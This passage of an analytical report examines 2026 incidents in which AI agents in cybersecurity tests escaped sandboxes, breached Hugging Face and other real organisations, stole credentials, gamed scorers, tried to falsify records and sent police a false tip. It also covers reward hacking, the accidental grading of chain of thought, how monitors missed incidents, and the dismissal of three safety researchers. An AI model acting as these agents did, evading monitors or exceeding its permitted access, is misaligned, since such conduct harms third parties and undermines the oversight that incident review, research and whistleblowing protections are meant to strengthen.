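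The warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight than they were for staff at the time. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many other alerts the responders handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published those figures. If there were hundreds, letting one test continue might have been a reasonable mistake. That defence is weak for July, when responders knew that agents had seized control of an internal system.

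OpenAI would have needed to do more than fix flaws, though. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 GMT on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents were using it to reach the internet again, by a different route. A more thorough repair might have delayed this by a few more days, but the reliable remedies were to keep the tests switched off or to cut the agents off from Artifactory.

Six days was plenty of time for either. On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym tests about five and a half hours after the alert. By the end of the next day, they had blocked the test completely, denied agents access to Artifactory and required stronger sandboxes. They could have taken the same steps on 5 July.

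A pause would also have been fairly cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs two days of work and that a breach costs 30 days, because the company has to investigate and rebuild. By the rule for weighing false alarms in the previous section, a pause is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a breach is more than

2/30 ≈ 7%,

even if the company cares nothing about the harm to anybody else. Including the harm to Hugging Face would lower the threshold further.

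OpenAI's delay after the May warning also mattered because the model behind most of the attack, unlike the shuttle's O-rings, was still learning. It was in training while agents were using the message board. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by breaking into off-limits parts of their environment. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents did this more often as the run went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, also rose sharply, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same.

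If OpenAI had investigated in late May, it might have closed the route to the internet and also trained a different model. By July, staff were testing agents that may have been more likely to cheat because earlier cheating had gone unnoticed. A near miss in AI training can make the next one more likely, which the usual comparison with aviation leaves out.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": unsolvable tasks, agents trained to persist for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks. The combination fits Perrow's account of accidents, but the individual factors were hardly rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and agents had been exchanging messages since May.

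OpenAI had also deliberately left out many of its usual safeguards, because ExploitGym measures the most a model can do and a model that refuses to hack would look less capable than it is. OpenAI has since found that agents given ChatGPT's instructions and software setup are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

This is a large improvement, but it would not make such tests safe by itself. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the safeguards had cut that number to seven, the attack might still have succeeded, because a single agent found the first way in and the others copied it. The gap in monitoring is harder to excuse, because a monitor that only watches would not have lowered the agents' scores. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on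 many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests.

### New rules for stopping a test

In August OpenAI set out changes to how it responds to such warnings, some of them already in force and others still in development:

- *Escalation triggers.* A list will define which behaviours staff must escalate, and how severe each one is. It will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
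- *A 30-minute rule.* The monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
- *Decision rights.* The company will specify who can pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

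OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where models can use tools, if the models are at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. It is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

These changes closely match the earlier failures. With the triggers in place, the team would have known in May that it had to report what it saw. The decision rights would have required a particular person to approve the restart on 7 July. The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

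The events of 19 July give a rough idea of how much the new rule might help. The alert came at 12:03 Greenwich time. At 14:43 agents stole credentials that let them read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under the new rule, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, 100 minutes before the theft, even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes to arrive and they had spent another 30 checking it.

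The phrase "false alarm" is a weak point in the rule. The alert of 27 June was accurate, because agents were scanning the network. But a tired responder could still call it false because scanning is normal in a hacking test. NASA had a strict rule about anomalies before the Columbia accident, and managers avoided it in October 2002 by classing a foam strike as something else. OpenAI's list of triggers will help only if it defines them by what the agents did, with no exception for tests where hacking is expected.

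### Would today's monitoring have given enough warning?

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The monitor probably would have found something, because the agents' written reasoning was often candid. One agent described an attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" before going ahead. Some agents tried to falsify their records, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its monitors read.

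Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". He was right that the evidence existed, but there was too much for people to read unaided.

The estimate still benefits from hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. It has not disclosed how much of that tuning went into the monitor used for the estimate. A monitor tuned to recognise one attack will do well on that attack, but it could do worse on the next one, which may look quite different.

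OpenAI also did not give a false alarm rate with the estimate. Suppose it runs 30,000 agents in a week, 1,200 of them join a message board, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Staff would receive 1,080 correct flags and 144 false ones, so about 88% of flags would be correct. But in an ordinary week with no message board, the same monitor would produce 150 flags, all of them false. Checking them would take 75 hours at half an hour each. After a few months of such weeks, staff might expect any new flag to be false.

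Even a perfect monitor would have helped with only the first of the five steps. An alert on about 10 July would have given the company roughly a day to act, and earlier warnings had already given it 46, 14 and 6 days. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the security staff, who investigated and let the test continue. The estimate therefore matters much less than whether staff would now respond differently, which OpenAI cannot learn by running a monitor over old records.

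Drills would be a better test. A separate team could stage a harmless escape without warning the responders and record how long they took to stop it. To test the monitor, OpenAI could run an unchanging version on tests the company had not yet studied, including uneventful ones, and publish the escapes the monitor caught and its false alarms. The company plans to check its defences regularly with decoys and automated probes, which could provide some of this evidence.

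### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated there.

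METR and Redwood's investigation corrected OpenAI's initial account that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. It found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI would have had trouble establishing this as credibly on its own.

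The investigators did not examine the missed warnings. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which included the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions concerned the models and the test, not the staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

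They also worked under some constraints. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, roughly $300 for each transcript. The researchers relied heavily on these models to read the transcripts, and found that the models made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it considered how the report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

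OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check key findings. CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's outside lawyers and has not published an account of the decisions in May, June and July. As far as the public record shows, nobody independent has examined why staff let the tests continue.

The public knows far more about how OpenAI's agents reasoned than about how the people supervising them did. By contrast, the law firm that investigated Cruise published what employees had written to one another and when executives learned of the dragging, even though it was also working for the company. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB could question FAA staff and publish its own conclusions.

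### Claims about haste

Some OpenAI employees say they had raised the problem beforehand. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in The New York Times, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that two of them emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no extra security measures followed.

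The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than the employees' memories alone. If the account is right, the warning passed through four of the five steps and failed at the last, as Robbie Miller's email did at Uber. It also described a condition rather than an event, and a system designed only to collect near misses would overlook that kind of precursor.

The emails do not show that release dates influenced the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch date would not directly explain any hurry to test it. A general habit of putting speed first could still have made staff reluctant to stop a test.

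In its August accounts, OpenAI blamed the models' training, missing safeguards and weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. It did not list time pressure among the causes. It did slow down afterwards, pausing some training and delaying its next model, Astra. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. This shows that the company could accept delays once it took the danger seriously.

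Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded this Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this. Engadget corrected its own story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and now understands that the only change was that the team's head left that post. A company spokesperson said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

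On the available evidence, it would be wrong to say that OpenAI closed the team. How it divides the work still matters because, by its own account, the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either its safety or its security procedures. Specialists in separate fields could each see part of the next problem and assume someone else was responsible for it.

In August OpenAI said it had not finished reviewing how staff had handled the warnings, and it does not appear to have published the results by early December. Its later disclosures have mostly been about who else the agents affected. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* reports that the company has notified governments, universities and other organisations whose websites its agents may have harmed. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders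 had made them public. None of this explains what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June or who decided that the tests could restart on 7 July.

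## What other organisations found when they checked their own records

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, a rival developer that makes the Claude models, began searching its own files for similar incidents. It had stored transcripts of its evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test task) but had generally reviewed only a sample of them. Anthropic found that Claude had already broken into the systems of three real organisations.

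Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began checking the company's records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts. By 24 July they had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the security company that had built the tests, and the victims, though it had reached only two of the three victims when it published its findings on 30 July.

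In each test, Claude had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When Claude got stuck, it sometimes searched online and attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, it accessed several hundred rows of a real company's live data.

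The search covered 141,006 runs, of which six had reached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. The danger was concentrated in a few badly built tests. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same task, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

### Why nobody had noticed

Reviewing a sample is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of the transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

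1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

A 95% chance would have required reviewing about 39% of them. The reviewer would then also have had to recognise the attack as real.

The real attacks were hard to spot in the logs, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, because models are supposed to hack during these tests, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of that expected activity. The real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Its staff normally check that a fictional company's name is not in use, but in this case they missed a little-known website.

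This explains why nobody spotted the attacks, but not why nobody spotted the open connection. Anyone could have found the connection without reading a transcript, by trying to load a public web page from a test machine before the tests began. This precursor was much easier to detect than the incidents it led to.

Hugging Face had detected its own intruders, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic did not explain why. Irregular says the website with the matching name lacked several common security practices, and an organisation with weak defences probably doesn't watch its logs closely either.

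### What the first search missed

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and had missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the research organisation that had studied OpenAI's agents.

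Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people about 153,000 hours at a minute each. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the scan. If the scan caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. But the check is weaker if staff used those cases to design the scan.

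Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further, milder cases in which models submitted forms on real websites and worked around access restrictions, some of them on US government sites. In one case, a Claude model doing example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

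The tip dates from 18 July, five days before Anthropic's first search. That search could not have found the tip because staff were looking only at hacking tests, the kind of test in which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

### Anthropic's explanation, and its revision

In July Anthropic listed several failures, both its own and Irregular's. Nobody had checked the connection or monitored the runs live, and the instructions set no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic followed the custom of blameless post-mortems and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a sensible way to treat a supplier, since Anthropic could have caught the mistake too.

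Anthropic was also lenient towards its models. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. Claude's written reasoning had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this. It also drew "cautious optimism" from the newest of the three models, which had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real.

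In September Anthropic withdrew much of this reassuring conclusion after researchers reran the near miss. They restarted the newest model from various points in its transcript, and on most attempts it kept attacking. Its restraint in July "may have been a lucky outcome".

The researchers also edited the transcript of another model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

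That reasoning could also mislead a safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as true, and so repeated its mistake.

Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Publishing within a week and correcting the account later was still the better choice, because other developers were using tests from the same supplier.

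### The changes of 31 August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that runs during tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

It asked outside testers to follow similar rules. They should cut tests off from the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that each task has a solution, because a stuck agent tends to look for one elsewhere. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and might lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

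Anthropic had been worried about security well before July. In April it began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, although this was where the danger was greatest.

### The AI Security Institute's live alert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught a similar problem while its tests were still running. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

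AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

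| Event | How the organisation found it | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's January incident | Assembling transcripts for METR | At least six months |
| Anthropic's earliest April incident | Searching stored transcripts | At least 12 weeks |
| False tip to the police | Reviewing more transcripts | 72 days |
| AISI's incident | Live alert about network traffic | Up to three days |

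AISI's share of affected runs, about one in 12, is not comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and included less serious actions in its count, such as registering accounts with outside services.

AISI benefited from monitoring network traffic, which looked odd whatever the agent believed about its situation. It was also lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring that AISI had not designed to supervise tests, and an agent that used only ordinary connections might have escaped notice for longer.

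The tests began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. AISI does not name any change it made in those four days. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It has since promised to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run.

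OpenAI's case had shown what agents might do once they were online, which was relevant to AISI because its agents were online from the start. AISI staff may have thought the case did not apply to them, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and AISI's environment was open on purpose.

### One faulty test and several companies

Anthropic's notice to Irregular soon reached other developers. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also attacked a real website from the same testing environment, and on 3 August AISI told OpenAI about GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) disclosed both cases on 4 August, having learned of each from the organisation that ran the test.

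Meta's case became public on 6 August, when The Information reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Meta confirmed this to Fortune (2026). Irregular told the Associated Press (2026) that this was the test-environment issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Irregular says its customers' later disclosures all stem from that one issue. If so, counting affected companies would overstate the number of separate faults. The case resembles the approach chart that crews from two airlines misread in 1974, because several companies depended on the same flawed product and each saw only its own results. But Irregular's account centres on a single test scenario, and two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from other scenarios, so correcting the fictional company's name would not have been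 enough.

The case involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is different. Frontier Security, an American start-up that was testing Moonshot's public model Kimi K3, disclosed it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found an open connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched the test's own published files for answers. It did not attack anyone. Frontier had built the test with free software from AISI and described the connection as a leak in the sandbox. AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users are responsible for configuring the software. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The case is evidence of another badly sealed test, but it should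 not be counted as a break-in.

METR also checked its own tests and reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). In the same post, it described two attacks by outsiders on its own systems, which it considered "near-misses". In one, the attackers stole a key to AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit, so it was an incident by the definitions used here.

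### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR had already tried to assemble a shared record. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some private information. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR thought such agents would be far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

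The report came with a list of 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. It would be easy to assume that the four companies had opened their files, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that most of the cases came from elsewhere:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
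| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private reports from participating companies | 2 |

The companies supplied the last two anonymously, so readers can't tell which company's agents were involved. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The list is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included only the most interesting ones in the list. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but it may publish more than its rivals, like the hospital units that recorded more drug errors because their staff were willing to discuss them.

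METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, if the companies applied it, because none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. By then, Anthropic's April incidents were recorded in transcripts that nobody had read.

After the Hugging Face breach, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic has since agreed to a METR inquiry that will last at least eight weeks, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allow employees to share confidential information. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI.

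Outsiders have also tested the companies' monitoring. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests in 2026, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Each took three weeks and revealed new weaknesses. Such tests can find a gap in monitoring before an agent finds it.

### When training scored the models' reasoning

Many of these searches depended on reading a model's chain of thought. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model might learn to leave out anything incriminating, so developers try to prevent this. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally rewarded or punished chains of thought during training.

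OpenAI found its error by building an automatic detection tool and running it on past training. Some of the AI graders that scored its models' work could see the models' reasoning. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT‑5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the share of affected training episodes at 8% for three Anthropic models. Anthropic's August post confirms that the error occurred in a fraction of its runs and attributes it to several configuration mistakes.

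OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as easy to monitor as before. Redwood, which OpenAI had invited to comment on a draft, said this evidence removed about 80% of its added concern about releasing the models.

Its remaining worry was about rare events. Suppose that a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time. The penalty would then apply to

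0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 1.5 in every 100,000 training attempts. OpenAI's measurements could easily miss so small an effect, yet in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind at roughly 3%. If they had, the developer would have lost a warning without knowing that there had been one.

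The importance of the error depends partly on how long it lasted, as with a faulty safeguard at a nuclear plant. At Anthropic it affected several models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have repeated the error after fixing it, but public evidence does not rule that out. Redwood said only that it hoped OpenAI's automatic detection would prevent a repeat.

A related problem persisted at Anthropic despite attempts to fix it. In February the company discarded three days of one model's training because the model had learned to game its rewards, and changed the training tasks to stop this happening again. By spring, new tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. In April Anthropic froze changes for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automatic checks as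 false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

### Did these organisations learn from one another?

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from one another's accidents but not from near misses that looked harmless, and the events of 2026 fit that pattern. METR's list of mostly harmless misbehaviour appeared in May, and nearly half of it came from Anthropic's own publications, but it did not prompt Anthropic to search its records in the two months that followed. Anthropic credits OpenAI's July disclosure of a break-in with a named victim with prompting the search, which began within two days.

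This is one company's reaction, so it is much weaker evidence than 18 years of airline records. The airline study also measured whether safety improved, while Anthropic's search shows only that the company checked its records. But the first search took only about a day to identify three incidents, and Anthropic could have run it at any time since April.

The organisations also tended to draw narrow lessons. Anthropic first searched for hacking tests that had an internet connection, and widened the search only after finding it had missed something. AISI left its own tests unchanged. Andrew Hale's advice to study each type of accident separately is sound, but it depends on defining the type well. Defining it as "an agent escapes from a sealed test" would have excluded both Anthropic's cases and AISI's, while defining it as "an agent in a test acts on real systems" would have included them all.

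News was also slow to reach organisations that needed it. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked a real company, and the next day AISI began testing the same model with open internet access. Neither Anthropic's July account nor AISI's incident report mentions either organisation warning the other. Anthropic told the victims and Irregular on 27 July and the public on 30 July, by which time AISI had already discovered the danger itself.

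## Dismissals and fear of blame: who reports an AI error

Searching stored transcripts can show what an AI agent did, but an organisation learns that an engineer thinks the tests are badly supervised only if the engineer tells somebody. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they had been doing their jobs, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

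### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissals followed a 1 September report in The Information that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for a leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Security staff called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

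They found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help study the records of the breach. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. OpenAI fired the three a week after the phone checks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

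The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, and the company replied the next day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement and some of the researchers' posts. The two sides disagree on most of the important points.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle confidential information? | Yes, they broke "clear policies" | They never shared any outside the company |
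| Was contact with outsiders the reason? | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Did their safety concerns play a part? | No, and it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe so |
| What explanation did they get? | It found a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | Nothing in writing |

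Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. If her account is right, she reported an honest mistake, as people are supposed to do in a just culture.

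The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may hold messages that justify the dismissals, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Balesni says the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed its secrets from the proposal he shared. The disappearing messages don't help either side much. Korbak calls them basic security practice, but their deletion also removed evidence that could have cleared him.

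### Why colleagues may stay silent either way

Other employees can't see the evidence either, so they have to decide whether to speak up on the basis of what they believe happened. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the dismissals were retaliation, and that a company that retaliates would fire one in ten people who take a concern to an outside evaluator. The employee's estimated risk of being fired is

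0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals will discourage staff from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. Someone who would accept only a 1% risk of being fired for raising a concern will stay silent even if they are 80% sure that OpenAI acted properly. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has to convince its staff that safety advocacy had nothing to do with the dismissals. This is harder because the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed.

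Fear of blame does the most damage when few people can see a danger. If ten people notice it and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 97%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10%, this falls to 65%. With only two witnesses, the same fear cuts the chance of a report from 51% to 19%. Dangers inside an unreleased model may have very few witnesses.

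There is little direct evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but this is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The question covers everything from a grave danger to an exaggerated sales claim, so the figure is weak evidence about safety reporting in particular.

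In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such a rule could resemble Anthropic's agreement with METR, under which Anthropic employees should share information with METR except in listed categories. One of these categories is model architectures, the internal designs that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking. A list like this protects secrets and helps worried employees know which conversations are safe.

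### What has happened since

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked him to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce outside scrutiny. But on 16 November, the company announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside it as "embedded assessors". The assessors will have access to some unreleased models, training processes and employees.

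The arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Assessors can't read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

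OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The programme should still improve outside knowledge of the models, but it is a poor channel for the employee who most needs one, because someone afraid of the company is unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company first.

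### Protection for AI staff since 2024

OpenAI's staff had earlier reasons to worry about speaking out. The public learned in May 2024 that the company's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising it, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. After a public outcry, OpenAI released former staff from the restriction and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

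That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them came from legal ones. They asked companies to allow criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

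OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline that March. Anonymity helps less when only a few people know about a problem, because the content of a report may reveal who wrote it.

California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows either that the developer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a danger.

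SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so it could protect a researcher who emailed an executive about a catastrophic danger but probably not one who sent the same message to METR. Many near misses would also fall short of the law's threshold. For example, an engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 would have had trouble showing a specific danger of 50 deaths.

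In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These rules also help most when somebody has broken a law, but near misses often involve no violation.

### Fear of blame in ordinary workplaces

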